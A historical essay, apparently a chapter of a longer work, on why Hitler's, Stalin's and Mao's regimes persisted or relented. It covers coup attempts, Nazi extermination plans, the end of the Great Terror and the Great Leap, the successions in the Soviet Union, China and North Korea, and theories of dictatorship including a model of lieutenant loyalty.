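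Several historians think Germany came close to winning. Harrison believes that economics decided the war in the end, but only from 1942. Before then the Axis powers, Germany, Italy and Japan, repeatedly beat richer opponents and at times seemed on the verge of complete success. He adds that poor countries under massive attack usually fell apart, as Russia had in the First World War, and that by every precedent the Soviet economy should have collapsed in 1941. Andrew Roberts, interviewed by Rees in *Most mistaken decision of WW2*, argues that if Germany had forced Stalin back behind the Urals (Stalin had a train ready on 16 October 1941), captured industry would have made up for Germany's economic weakness. Gordon asks why Hitler did not send a few of his armoured divisions to North Africa instead, where they might have reached the oil of the Middle East by mid-1942.

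Tooze is sceptical of all this. He thinks the invasion was already likely to fail by early August 1941 and that the real puzzle is why the Allies took so long to win. But in his own account, the German victory of 1940 depended heavily on chance. The plan that beat France sent the German armour through the Ardennes in one tightly packed column, and the Germans knew that if the Allies managed to counterattack it, Germany would lose the war. Luck could therefore have shortened the regime as easily as prolonged it. Hitler might have fallen after seven years, before most of the killing, if the Germans had been less lucky in May 1940, or ruled from the Atlantic to the Volga if they had been luckier in 1941. Kershaw is right that the regime's aims kept exposing it to disaster, but it was much less certain how soon disaster would come.

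Kershaw also doubts that the regime could have outlived Hitler, since nobody had arranged a succession and no other Nazi leader had a following like his. That is plausible, although most regimes survive a dictator's natural death. Hitler was 56 when he killed himself, so a victorious Germany might not have had to replace him for another twenty years.

### Why nobody inside Germany stopped him

The attempt that might have changed the most was made by Georg Elser, a carpenter with no organisation behind him. He spent more than thirty nights hollowing out a pillar in the Munich beer hall where Hitler spoke every November. His bomb went off exactly on time on 8 November 1939 and killed eight people, but Hitler had left thirteen minutes earlier to catch a train because fog had grounded his plane. Jones and Olken's study of assassinations, described earlier, relies on this kind of luck.

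At that point the war was ten weeks old and the regime had killed only a small fraction of its eventual victims. Hitler's designated successor, Hermann Göring, had tried to avoid war with Britain that summer. Nobody can know whether Göring would have made peace, but it is hard to imagine the invasion of the Soviet Union without Hitler, or the killing of Europe's Jews without that invasion.

The generals had better access to Hitler and did nothing. Tooze says Halder took a loaded pistol to his meetings with Hitler in the autumn of 1939, and only his oath of loyalty kept him from using it. A year later the army had beaten France and the mood had changed. Kershaw writes that Hitler was very popular with both the public and the elite for most of his rule, and he thinks only the armed forces or a lone assassin could have posed a serious threat.

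Officers finally attempted a coup on 20 July 1944, six weeks after the Allied landings in Normandy. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg carried a briefcase bomb into a conference at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and left the room before it exploded. He had managed to arm only one of his two charges, and the heavy oak table shielded Hitler from most of the blast. The conspirators had planned to take over Berlin with the reserve army, on the pretext of putting down a revolt. Once officers in the capital learned that Hitler was alive, they stopped obeying the conspirators, and a firing squad shot Stauffenberg that night. Kershaw notes that the plot's leaders knew they had no popular support.

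By the time of the July 1944 plot, the regime had already murdered most of the six million Jews it would kill. A successful coup would still have saved a great many lives, because roughly half of the German soldiers who died in the war died after that date, as did hundreds of thousands of prisoners and civilians.

Italy's leaders removed their dictator without violence, a year before an attempt to remove Hitler failed. Benito Mussolini had ruled since 1922. Allied troops landed in Sicily on 10 July 1943, and on the night of 24 July the Fascist Grand Council, a body of senior party leaders, voted 19 to 8 to ask the king to take back command of the armed forces. The next day King Victor Emmanuel III dismissed Mussolini and had police arrest him as he left the palace, and hardly anyone resisted.

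Unlike Germany, Italy still had a party body with the legal standing to meet and vote against its leader, and a head of state who could appoint someone else. Hitler had taken over the presidency when Paul von Hindenburg died in August 1934, and from then on soldiers swore their oath to him personally. Nazi leaders sometimes discussed creating a party senate to settle the succession, but Hitler never allowed it. According to Kershaw, Mussolini's fall ended any chance that he would.

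Even so, Italy's institutions removed Mussolini only after twenty-one years, when the country was losing a war on its own soil. His dismissal did not end the violence. When the new government surrendered in September, German troops occupied most of the country, put Mussolini in charge of a puppet state and began deporting Italian Jews to Auschwitz.

### Fighting on after defeat was certain

Some of Hitler's own ministers saw early that Germany could not win. Tooze's *Chartbook Newsletter 25* reports that Fritz Todt, who ran arms production, asked Hitler to negotiate a peace after the defeat at Moscow. Todt died in a plane crash on 8 February 1942, and Albert Speer replaced him. Speer promised that better organisation and willpower would close the gap with the Allies. Output did rise, with tank production growing from about 6,200 in 1942 to 18,300 in 1944, but the Allies still built three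 times as many in 1944. *Hitler's American dream*, a Times Higher Education review of Tooze's book, says Speer's success shut down the argument that Germany could not win and so needed a political way out, and judges that he did perhaps more than anyone else to prolong the war.

Germany also had nobody to negotiate with, because Britain and the United States announced in January 1943 that they would accept only unconditional surrender. *Logics of War*, by the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2013), explains why a few wars go this way. Most wars end when the fighting shows each side what it can realistically get, and the median war between states lasts about four months. But when one side decides that its enemy is aggressive by nature and will break any agreement, it will settle for nothing less than removing the enemy's government.

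Weisiger argues that this belief tends to arise when a state attacks because it fears that its enemies are growing stronger, and justifies the attack with threats that do not exist. That closely describes Hitler's reasoning in 1939 and 1941. Germany had also broken its 1938 agreement on Czechoslovakia and its 1939 pact with Stalin, so the Allies had good reason to think that a peace with Hitler would not last. Bellamy's point that outsiders can sometimes stop mass killing by protecting a government's core interests was of little use here, because conquest and the killing were among those interests.

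The war also lasted as long as it did for reasons within Germany. The leaders expected to hang for their crimes. After the July 1944 plot against Hitler, the regime executed suspected plotters, and in the last months of the war it executed thousands of soldiers for desertion. The army also remained very good at defending. Harrison thinks the Allies could beat it only by building up a huge advantage in men and weapons, which took until 1944.

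### What Germany planned to do after winning

German officials wrote down what they planned to do with the empire they hoped to conquer. On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion of the Soviet Union, the senior civil servants of the main ministries met General Georg Thomas, the armed forces' chief economic expert. According to the record of the meeting, they accepted that "many millions of people will die of starvation" if Germany took the food it wanted. Herbert Backe, the agriculture official behind what historians call the Hunger Plan, put the Soviet Union's "surplus population" at 20 to 30 million, and Himmler and Göring repeated the figure. Tooze stresses that the planners expected these deaths within about a year, and that the army included the policy in instructions to thousands of its officers.

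The Germans carried out only part of the plan. To starve a city like Kiev or Minsk, the army would have had to seal it off from the countryside, and it had no troops to spare. Townspeople bought food on the black market or went to live with relatives in villages, and local commanders began handing out some rations to keep order. In an interview with Rees in *The Nazi killing mentality*, Tooze concluded that starving whole cities was unrealistic. The Germans could starve only people they had already confined, mainly prisoners of war and Jews. Leningrad is a partial exception. The army surrounded it, and between 600,000 and a million civilians died there, most of them from hunger. So the plan could work wherever Germany had enough soldiers, and victory would have freed a great many for the task.

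The SS had a longer-term scheme, the Generalplan Ost (General Plan East), which Himmler approved in July 1942. At least ten million Germans would settle in eastern Europe over 20 to 30 years. To make room, Germany would remove 80 to 85 per cent of Poles, 75 per cent of Belarusians and 64 per cent of Ukrainians. The lowest estimate in the drafts was that 31 million people would be removed, or about 45 million allowing for population growth. Neither figure includes the Jews, whose disappearance the planners took for granted.

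The drafts left it unclear where these people would go. Some were to work as slave labourers, which the plan's author, the agronomist Konrad Meyer, expected to cut building costs by 40 per cent. Many of the others would have died on the way. By the end of 1942 officials were also discussing the "physical annihilation" of Poles and Ukrainians. Removing 31 to 45 million people over 20 to 30 years would have meant removing about 1 to 2.25 million a year until between 1962 and 1972. From 1939 to 1945 the regime killed about two million people a year.

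The SS tested the plan in the Zamość region of south-eastern Poland from late 1942. It sorted villagers by age, sex and supposed danger, separated children from their parents, and sent the group it considered most dangerous to Auschwitz and Majdanek. Tens of thousands fled to the forests, and many fought back. The operation tied up thousands of police and troops, and the SS abandoned it in the summer of 1943.

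Judging by Zamość, the whole plan would probably have met resistance that even a victorious army might have struggled to contain. The regime might also have spared more people because it needed workers, as it had fed some of the cities because it needed order. Other officials in the government fiercely attacked one draft of the plan in 1942. Himmler responded by having Meyer write another, and its final version set the same goal. In all these documents, the planners treated the killing as work for the next generation, and none of the documents set an end date near 1945.

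## Stalin and Mao: killing that fell when the ruler relented or died

Stalin and Mao both called off the killing, at least for a time, whereas Hitler never did and nobody inside Germany managed to stop him. Stalin ended the Great Terror in November 1938, and Mao gave up the Great Leap Forward in stages between 1960 and 1962. Each then ruled for another fourteen years. Persecution fell again after Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976, under successors from their own parties, some of whom had helped run the killing.

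### Stalin halts the Great Terror

In July 1937 Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, gave every region a quota of people to arrest. The targets were criminals, priests, former members of banned parties and, above all, "kulaks", the better-off peasants whom the state had dispossessed a few years earlier. The first quotas came to 75,950 people to shoot and 193,000 to send to camps, all within four months. *Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov's biography of Yezhov, links the deadline to the elections of 12 December 1937. A new constitution had given the vote to many of the people targeted, and regional party leaders feared how they would vote.

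The police exceeded both the quotas and the deadline. Regional chiefs kept requesting higher quotas, and Moscow kept approving them. Omsk province started with a quota of 1,000 executions. By December its troika, a panel of the local police chief, party secretary and prosecutor, had sentenced 11,050 people to death. Parallel operations against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities, whom Stalin suspected of spying, had no quotas. Together these operations account for most of the 682,000 recorded shootings, and Gregory, in *Russia's re-Stalinization*, puts the average at about 1,400 executions a day.

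On 15 November 1938 the Politburo, the party's top committee, told the troikas to stop hearing cases, and two days later it ended the mass operations. The halt followed a schedule set in mid-September, when the Politburo gave new troikas two months to clear the backlog of cases against minorities. By 1 November they had sentenced another 63,921 people to death. The police chief in Crimea did not realise the order to stop was serious. He and his men shot 770 people on 28 and 29 November, and in December the police arrested him for it. Soviet files record roughly 2,600 political executions for 1939, less than 1 per cent of the figure for 1938.

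Stalin had practical reasons to stop the killing. By the summer of 1938 the prisons were overcrowded and investigations were dragging on. The police were also becoming a danger to Stalin himself, because they could frame anyone and their chief, Yezhov, hid bad news from him. In June the police chief for the Far East, Genrikh Lyushkov, walked across the border to the Japanese. A month later the chief in Spain, Aleksandr Orlov, disappeared too, and Yezhov put off telling Stalin. Yezhov had also been moving his own officers into provincial party posts. When the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov complained to Stalin that the police were fabricating a case against him, Stalin questioned the officers in his office.

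Stalin removed Yezhov gradually. In April he gave him a second ministry to run, and in August he made Lavrenty Beria, the party leader of Georgia, his deputy. Yezhov began drinking heavily and resigned on 23 November. Beria replaced him, arrested him the following April and had him shot in February 1940.

Stalin may also have thought the job was largely done, since he later credited the repression with the smooth conduct of the elections. But he never declared it finished, and in the resolution of 17 November the leaders wrote that the purge of spies was incomplete and blamed enemies inside the NKVD for the arrest of innocent people. There is little sign that his colleagues pushed him to stop. Yezhov himself chaired the commission that drafted the resolution. Georgy Malenkov, a rising party official, helped bring Yezhov down, but Jansen and Petrov think he could have acted only at Stalin's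 instigation, and that Stalin planned the end of the mass operations just as he had planned the beginning. That seems right, and blaming Yezhov allowed Stalin to reverse the policy without admitting that it had been his.

### Mao retreats from the Great Leap

Mao also blamed others, but he stopped less abruptly. His retreat from the Great Leap took more than a year, although Goldhagen (2009), in *How Eliminationist Assaults End*, writes that he halted it almost overnight in 1961. Mao had eased the campaign once before, in early 1959, but that summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao took this as a personal attack and responded with the 1959 purge already mentioned, which began with Peng. Officials now feared being labelled "rightists", and the worst of the famine came after that meeting.

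The lasting retreat began in November 1960, when Premier Zhou Enlai, with Mao's approval, sent out an emergency directive that let peasants farm small private plots and trade at local markets again. Early in 1961 China started buying millions of tonnes of grain abroad, mostly from Canada and Australia. That summer the party gave up the compulsory communal canteens, where local officials had been able to starve people by refusing to serve them. It sent about 20 million people from the cities back to the villages so the state had fewer people to feed. By early 1962 it had moved control of farming from communes of several thousand households to teams of a few dozen. The official death rate rose from 10.8 per thousand in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960, then fell to 10 in 1962.

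Damage to the state explains most of this. Grain output had fallen from about 200 million tonnes in 1958 to about 143 million in 1960, and in the summer of 1960 some of the largest cities had only a few days' supply left. The Leap had been meant to multiply output, so nobody could think it had achieved its goal.

Pressure from colleagues made Mao press on in 1959 but later helped make him relent. By late 1960 the shortages had reached the cities and he could no longer dismiss them as rightist inventions, so he let Zhou and the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, organise the recovery. When investigators found that around a million people had died in a single prefecture, Xinyang, Mao blamed class enemies who he said had taken over the local government. Liu was blunter, telling a conference of 7,000 officials in January 1962 that in some places the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made.

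Both rulers kept the power to resume the killing, as SSRC's *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy* points out, and both did so. In the spring of 1940 Stalin had about 22,000 Polish officers, policemen and other prisoners shot. In 1943 and 1944 he deported whole peoples, including the Chechens and the Crimean Tatars, to Central Asia and Siberia. Beria reported in 1953 that the authorities had arrested, killed or exiled 270,000 people in Lithuania since 1944, a tenth of the population.

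Mao called for renewed class struggle in September 1962, and in 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, partly to get rid of Liu. He had seen what Stalin's colleagues did to Stalin's reputation, which gave him another reason to distrust colleagues who corrected him. His supporters called Liu "China's Khrushchev". Liu died in detention in 1969 and Peng in 1974.

### Stalin's last purges

Stalin's final campaigns killed far fewer people than the Great Terror, but their victims included men close to him. In early 1949 he dismissed the leaders of the Leningrad party organisation and their allies in Moscow, who had held a trade fair without proper permission. The police accused them of building a rival centre of power. The most senior victim was Nikolai Voznesensky, a Politburo member who ran state planning. A court sentenced him and five others to death on 30 September 1950, and they were shot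 within hours. About 200 more people, many of them relatives, received sentences. Malenkov and Beria had helped prepare the case.

The campaign against Soviet Jews began in January 1948, when police agents murdered Solomon Mikhoels, the actor who chaired the wartime Jewish Anti-Fascist Committee, and made it look like a road accident. A year later the newspapers began attacking "rootless cosmopolitans", most of them with Jewish names. In August 1952 the regime shot thirteen people connected with the committee. Stalin also imprisoned the Jewish wife of his former closest deputy, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 13 January 1953 *Pravda*, the party newspaper, accused a group of doctors, most of them Jewish, of murdering Soviet leaders in their care and planning to murder more.

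Many people then and since have thought that the Doctors' Plot was the start of a new great purge. The best evidence is a speech Stalin gave to the party's Central Committee in October 1952, which Joseph Torigian describes in *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, his 2022 book on the Soviet and Chinese successions. Stalin harshly attacked his old colleagues Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan. He also replaced the Politburo with a much larger Presidium full of younger men, and left Molotov and Mikoyan out of its inner Bureau. Torigian writes that historians agree Stalin meant to liquidate the older leaders. *Pravda* also accused the security police of missing the doctors' alleged conspiracy, and a similar charge had brought Yezhov to power in 1936.

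There is much less evidence that Stalin planned killing on the scale of 1937. Historians have found no order for the rumoured deportation of all Soviet Jews, and Norman Naimark thinks we will never know whether Stalin planned it (*Stalin killed millions. A Stanford historian answers the question, was it genocide?*, Stanford News). Police files show about 1,600 political executions in each of 1951 and 1952, compared with more than 328,000 in each year of the Great Terror.

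The camps held far more people than before. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* puts the number at about 2.5 million, though Gulag History puts the peak above three million. Officially, fewer than 1% of prisoners died in 1952, compared with about 25% in 1942. The real rate may have been somewhat higher because camps released dying prisoners, but most of the fall in killing still came before Stalin's death. His death removed the danger of another purge and most of the camp system that had outlasted the earlier purges.

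### From the deathbed to the secret speech

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 1953 | Guards find Stalin helpless after a stroke |
| 5 March | His colleagues share out the top posts a few hours before he dies; Malenkov becomes premier and Beria takes over a merged police ministry |
| 10 March | Beria frees Molotov's wife, the day after Stalin's funeral |
| 13 March | Beria orders a review of the Doctors' Plot and other recent cases |
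| 27 March | The government decrees an amnesty |
| 4 April | *Pravda* clears the doctors; Beria forbids torture |
| 13 May | Beria proposes lifting restrictions on where citizens may live |
| 17 June | Soviet troops put down an uprising in East Germany |
| 26 June | Army officers arrest Beria in the Kremlin |
| 23 December | A court convicts Beria, and an officer shoots him |

On 5 March, while Stalin was still alive, the leaders dissolved his Bureau, brought back Molotov and Mikoyan, and dropped most of the younger men he had promoted five months earlier. They had no right to do this without a party congress.

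The 1953 amnesty covered people with sentences of up to five years, those convicted of economic crimes whatever their sentence, minors, the elderly, pregnant women, mothers of young children and the incurably ill. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG* notes that Russian governments had traditionally granted amnesties when a tsar died or a war ended. Stalin had done so himself. Alexopoulos (2004), in *Amnesty 1945*, describes the release of more than half a million prisoners after the victory over Germany, the largest of his rule. The camps refilled within a few years of that release, but after 1953 their population kept falling, and by the start of 1956 they held fewer than 800,000 people.

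Nikita Khrushchev, then a party secretary with less standing than Malenkov, Beria or Molotov, led the plot against Beria. Because Beria's men guarded the Kremlin, the plotters hid Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the war hero, and other officers in a room next to the Presidium's meeting. Accounts of the meeting conflict. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that Malenkov lost his nerve and pressed the button that summoned the officers before anyone had voted. Some members had expected only to move Beria to the oil ministry, and thought the soldiers who walked in were staging a military coup.

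Beria's colleagues then refused to let him speak to the Central Committee, a step Torigian says even Stalin had not taken in the 1930s. They replaced the chief prosecutor with a more compliant one and appointed a general who had arrested Beria to the court that tried him. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup.

Stalin's heirs dealt with Beria, their most dangerous rival, much as Stalin would have done, but they did not then kill one another. Tikhonov notes that Beria was the last major political figure in Soviet history to be executed. When Molotov, Malenkov and others tried and failed to remove Khrushchev in 1957, he sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to manage a power station. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and gave him a pension.

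On 25 February 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin in a closed session of a party congress. He said that 98 of the 139 members and candidates elected to the Central Committee in 1934 had been arrested and shot, and that Stalin had personally approved lists of thousands of people to execute. He did not mention that in July 1937, as party leader in Moscow, he had reported to Stalin that his province had registered 41,305 kulaks and criminals, 8,500 of them for shooting. In 1956 commissions released most of the remaining political prisoners, but that autumn Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, where about 2,500 people died.

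### Why Stalin's heirs eased the terror

The camps were expensive, and some police officials had wanted to shrink them for years. As Tikhonov explains, a deputy minister named Stepan Mamulov proposed in 1951 to move 1.8 million prisoners out of the camps and into exile in remote regions, where they would work for wages, which would save the state eight billion roubles a year. The amnesty of 1953 covered almost the same mix of offences. Thieves of public property, for example, made up 35 per cent of Mamulov's list and 33 per cent of those released. This explains how Beria could draw up a plan within three weeks to free more than a million people.

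The cost of the camps cannot explain the timing, though, because they had been just as expensive in 1951. Mamulov's colleagues rejected his plan that year, the head of the Gulag warned that it would seriously damage the economy, and the police never took it to the Politburo. An amnesty needed a political decision, and nobody was likely to press Stalin for one. Cost also does not explain why the new leaders cleared the doctors or banned torture.

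Stalin's successors had personal reasons to curb the terror. Stalin had attacked Molotov and Mikoyan in public and jailed Molotov's wife. Lazar Kaganovich's brother had killed himself after the police accused him of belonging to a hostile organisation. Beria belonged to Georgia's Mingrelian minority, whose officials Stalin had recently begun to purge. Molotov later claimed that Beria had hinted to him that he had murdered Stalin. The story is poor evidence of murder, but if it is true, it suggests that Beria expected his colleagues to be grateful. Fear for their own lives also fits the order in which the leaders acted. They undid the cases closest to the leadership within weeks, while most political prisoners waited three years. Uprisings in the camps in 1953 and 1954 helped to persuade them to go further.

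Torigian argues that the struggle among Stalin's successors had little to do with principle. Beria's reforms were popular, and the others feared that he was building up his own prestige. They feared his files even more, because he could eavesdrop on them and had papers showing what each had done under Stalin. Khrushchev had overseen mass repression in Ukraine, and Beria's memoranda criticised Soviet conduct there. In the documents, Beria's position on East Germany is close to Molotov's, with little sign of the softness often cited as the reason for his fall.

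This convincingly explains why Beria fell, but not why the terror eased. His rivals would have reversed the thaw after his death if it had been only his bid for popularity, but they kept it. Khrushchev had also written a memorandum on Latvia that June that read much like Beria's on Ukraine and Lithuania. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*, Torigian himself describes a shared feeling after both Stalin and Mao that this must never happen again. He adds that Molotov supported most of the rehabilitations before 1957, and that they did not speed up after Molotov's defeat. Rivalry may have decided who led the thaw and who took the credit, but all the main contenders wanted some version of it, and their fear of another Stalin seems the best explanation.

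### China after Mao

Mao died on 9 September 1976. On 6 October his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested the Gang of Four, made up of Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three allies who had risen with her in the Cultural Revolution. Marshal Ye Jianying, the defence minister, backed him. Hua summoned three of them to a late-night meeting where guards were waiting, much as Khrushchev had caught Beria. Unlike Beria, none of the four was executed. In 1981 a court gave Jiang and one of the others suspended death sentences, which later became life imprisonment.

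Most of the killing in the Cultural Revolution took place between 1967 and 1971, much of it by soldiers and new local governments that were restoring order. So in China, as in the Soviet Union, the number of deaths fell well before the ruler died. Torigian thinks Mao understood that the campaign had been a disaster. In 1975 Mao called on Deng Xiaoping, whom he had purged years earlier, to repair the damage, then decided that Deng was going too far and purged him again.

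The system that selected the victims remained in place until Mao died, and the party then took it apart. The party cleared millions of people of old charges, including over half a million "rightists" it had condemned in the late 1950s. From 1979 it dropped the labels, such as "landlord" and "rich peasant", that had marked families for persecution in one campaign after another.

Historians disagree about how much this depended on who won the succession. Torigian argues that Hua and Deng wanted much the same things and that Hua began many of the reforms. He says Deng pushed Hua aside by 1981 because Deng had joined the revolution earlier and had close ties to the army. Wemheuer's 2024 review of Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* finds this only partly convincing. The radicals still governed Shanghai in 1976 and had built a workers' militia there outside the army's control. They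 also had good reason to play down their ambitions once they were on trial. Deng's reforms of the 1980s went far beyond what Hua had proposed.

If Wemheuer is right, a victory for the Gang of Four might have kept the persecution going. According to Shih's review of *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Torigian finds that prestige and control of the army and police decided the successions to both Stalin and Mao. Fortunately for China, the Gang had little of either, but officials' support for a thaw would not have been enough to defeat a better-armed faction.

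Deng's thaw had limits as well. The state executed thousands of people in a campaign against crime that began in 1983, and in June 1989 the army killed at least several hundred protesters and bystanders in Beijing. But the change lasted among the leaders, and Hua kept a seat on the Central Committee until 2002.

### North Korea: two successions and no thaw

A ruler's death does not always bring a relaxation like the one in the Soviet Union in the spring of 1953, after Stalin died. In North Korea, Kim Il-sung died in office on 8 July 1994, and his son Kim Jong-il on 17 December 2011. The regime survived both deaths, as most regimes do, and no comparable relaxation followed.

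Kim Jong-il took over just before a famine that killed, by careful estimates, between 600,000 and a million people. He gave priority to the army and kept the political prison camps. His son, Kim Jong-un, was in his twenties when he inherited power. In December 2013 he had his uncle Jang Song-thaek executed, although Jang had been one of the most powerful men in the country and had helped him settle into power. In 2017 North Korean agents killed his half-brother with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport.

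A United Nations commission estimated in 2014 that North Korea's camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners. Earlier estimates had run as high as 200,000, and the commission thought prisoners' deaths accounted for part of the fall. Since 2020 North Koreans have faced the death penalty for distributing South Korean films.

Kim Il-sung took care to prevent a successor from denouncing him as Khrushchev had denounced Stalin. In August 1956, six months after Khrushchev's secret speech, several senior officials criticised Kim's personality cult at a Central Committee meeting. He expelled them, took some back when Soviet and Chinese envoys insisted, and then purged them and their allies over the next few years. He began preparing his son for power in the early 1970s and made him commander of the army in 1991. When Kim Il-sung died in 1994, no old comrades with an independent reputation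 were left to share out the posts.

An heir in this position has little reason to start a thaw. He rules because he is his father's son, so calling his father a murderer would undermine his own claim to rule. Hua had a milder form of this problem because his claim rested on Mao's choice. He promised at first to uphold whatever Mao had decided, which gave Deng an opening against him. But Mao had persecuted some of the officials around Hua, and they could remove Hua, whereas nobody in North Korea could remove a Kim.

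North Korea is only one country, and its two successions are not independent tests. It also differs from the Soviet Union and China in ways unrelated to inheritance. Above all, its war with South Korea, a richer state that speaks the same language, never formally ended. Its leaders could reasonably fear that a thaw would end in absorption by the South.

Other sons have behaved differently. Chiang Ching-kuo had run Taiwan's secret police for his father, Chiang Kai-shek, yet in 1987 he lifted the martial law his father's regime had imposed. He faced an organised opposition and depended on American goodwill. Bashar al-Assad allowed open political discussion in Syria for a few months after inheriting power in 2000, then jailed many of those who had taken part, and later fought a war that killed far more people than his father had. The killing also fell in Equatorial Guinea when power passed within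 the family, but there the nephew took power by overthrowing his uncle and having him shot.

Family succession therefore does not rule out a thaw, but it makes one less likely when the ruler has also removed everyone who could refuse his choice. Stalin seems to have been working towards something similar, though without an heir, when he filled his new Presidium with younger men in October 1952. He had his fatal stroke less than five months later, so Molotov, Mikoyan and the others he had threatened were still alive to take back their posts. If he had lived a few more years, officials who owed him their careers and had never had cause to fear him might have chosen his successor.

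## Theories of why extreme regimes should be brief or lasting

Western theorists did not expect Stalin's successors to reduce the terror. The philosopher Hannah Arendt had argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that terror was the essence of rule like Stalin's and Hitler's, and that it grew once the real opponents were gone. In 1956, when the Soviet camps were emptying, the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski still expected such regimes to become more total over time.

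### Could only outsiders end totalitarian rule?

Friedrich and Brzezinski's *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956) defined a totalitarian regime by six features: an official ideology that covers all of life, a single mass party usually led by one man, a police force that rules by terror, and central control of communications, weapons and the economy. Friedrich and Brzezinski thought an overthrow from within was very unlikely, because a revolt needs people who can meet, publish and find arms, and a regime with all six features leaves almost nobody able to do so. The two such regimes that had fallen by then, Hitler's and Mussolini's, had both been losing a war.

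Jeane Kirkpatrick, later the American ambassador to the United Nations, made the best-known political case for this view in "Dictatorships and Double Standards", a 1979 essay in the magazine *Commentary*. She argued that traditional autocrats such as the Shah of Iran mostly leave people's work, worship and family life alone, and that this preserves institutions from which a democracy could grow. She said communist governments claim control over all these parts of life, and she saw no reason to expect one to turn itself into a democracy.

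The thaw of 1953 refuted the idea that these regimes needed mass terror, since the Soviet party kept power for decades with far less of it. The thaw did not contradict Kirkpatrick's claim, because the Soviet Union was still not a democracy. The events of 1989 to 1991 did contradict it, as communist parties gave up power across Eastern Europe and then in Moscow, mostly without bloodshed and without a foreign invasion. Outsiders did influence the outcome in Eastern Europe, where the regimes had relied on Soviet troops and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declined to send them, but the Soviet Union had no such protector to lose.

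A defender of Kirkpatrick could reply that the regimes that fell in 1989 had stopped being totalitarian long before. A discussion published by the political scientist Yascha Mounk credits the distinction between totalitarian and authoritarian regimes to the sociologist Juan Linz, who lived under Franco in Spain and saw that Franco's rule, though undemocratic, was quite different from Hitler's or Stalin's. But if a totalitarian regime can become authoritarian by itself and then fall, it has still ended from within, though more slowly.

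A regime that has softened can also harden again. In a Kellogg Institute podcast, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China, which softened greatly after Mao, is now closer to totalitarianism than to authoritarianism.

A narrower version of the old view holds up fairly well. None of the ten regimes compared earlier fell to an unaided popular revolt at the peak of its killing.

### What fear hides from a ruler

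The economist Ronald Wintrobe's *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) gives a reason to expect trouble inside such regimes, which he called the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who punishes disloyalty hears only professions of loyalty, so he cannot tell his real supporters from people who only fear him. The more power he has over people, the more reason they have to hide what they think. Because he never feels secure, he overpays the groups he most relies on, such as the army or the party, and represses the others, which makes everyone still more careful about what they tell him.

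A dictator cannot easily get the truth from others. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of economic models of dictatorship, point out that a free press would inform his subjects as well as him. A secret police would inform only him, but he would have to share power and money with it. They cite Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, who called a mass meeting in December 1989 to show how much support he had and was visibly surprised when the crowd turned on him.

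The regimes that killed more people made worse mistakes. Mao's officials requisitioned grain based on invented harvest figures, and Yezhov hid news of defections from Stalin. But the dilemma does not explain every fatal error. Hitler's generals planned to beat the Red Army within a few hundred kilometres of the border because they underestimated it themselves, not because they were flattering him.

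Misinformed regimes do not necessarily fall, either. Mao's famine killed tens of millions, but the party stayed in power. Egorov and Sonin, with a co-author, found in earlier work that dictators with more oil allow less media freedom, and explain that a rich dictator can stay in power while out of touch. Regimes seem able to survive misjudging their own subjects for a long time, but they often fall when they misjudge a stronger army.

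Fear also hides a regime's opponents from one another. In a simple model in Egorov and Sonin's survey, a revolt succeeds if enough people join, and each person wants to join only if it will succeed. If everyone expects the others to join, everyone does, and if everyone expects them to stay at home, nobody does. A hated regime can therefore last for decades and then collapse in a week, even if public opinion of it hasn't changed. Caplan (2007) makes a similar point in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, arguing that the economist Ludwig von Mises badly overestimated how much the threat of revolution disciplines dictators. Mises believed that they had to follow public opinion or face overthrow.

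Wintrobe also distinguished "tinpot" dictators, who want only to stay in office, from totalitarians, who want as much power over people as they can get. In his theory, when the economy fails and loyalty falls, a tinpot represses more to stay in office, while a totalitarian eases off because his efforts gain him less power. Mao's retreat in 1960–62 fits this, but Pol Pot's rule does not, because he purged harder as the harvests failed.

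### Why a threatened ruler prefers loyal incompetents

Rulers have good reason to fear their officials. Egorov and Sonin cite a count by Svolik in which coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. In Egorov and Sonin's model, this fear leads a ruler to choose worse subordinates.

Suppose a ruler faces a challenge, such as a plot or a wave of protest. With probability *θ* the challenge is weak and will fail whatever anyone does. Otherwise it is strong, and it succeeds only if the ruler's chief lieutenant changes sides. The lieutenant always recognises a strong challenge. He recognises a weak one with probability *λ*, which measures his competence, and otherwise mistakes it for a strong one. The challengers offer him a reward *b*. If he betrays the ruler and the challenge turns out to be weak, the ruler punishes him with a loss of *c*. If the challenge was strong, the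 ruler is gone and cannot punish anyone. A lieutenant who believes that he is looking at a strong challenge will therefore betray the ruler if

*b* > *c* × (1 − *λ*) × *θ* / (1 − *θ*)

The right-hand side shrinks as competence rises, so a more competent lieutenant will betray the ruler for a smaller reward. If four challenges in five are weak, a lieutenant who recognises half of the weak ones will change sides only for a reward worth more than twice the punishment. One who recognises 90 per cent of them will do it for a reward worth more than 0.4 times the punishment. He is as loyal by temperament as the first, but betrayal is less risky for him because he is more often right that the ruler is finished.

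The ruler has to weigh this against the harm a foolish lieutenant does by raising false alarms and wasting resources on harmless enemies. The more a ruler would lose by falling from power, and the more likely a serious challenge is, the more he should prefer a foolish one. With propaganda, he can choose a more competent lieutenant, because one who thinks the ruler is strong is harder to bribe.

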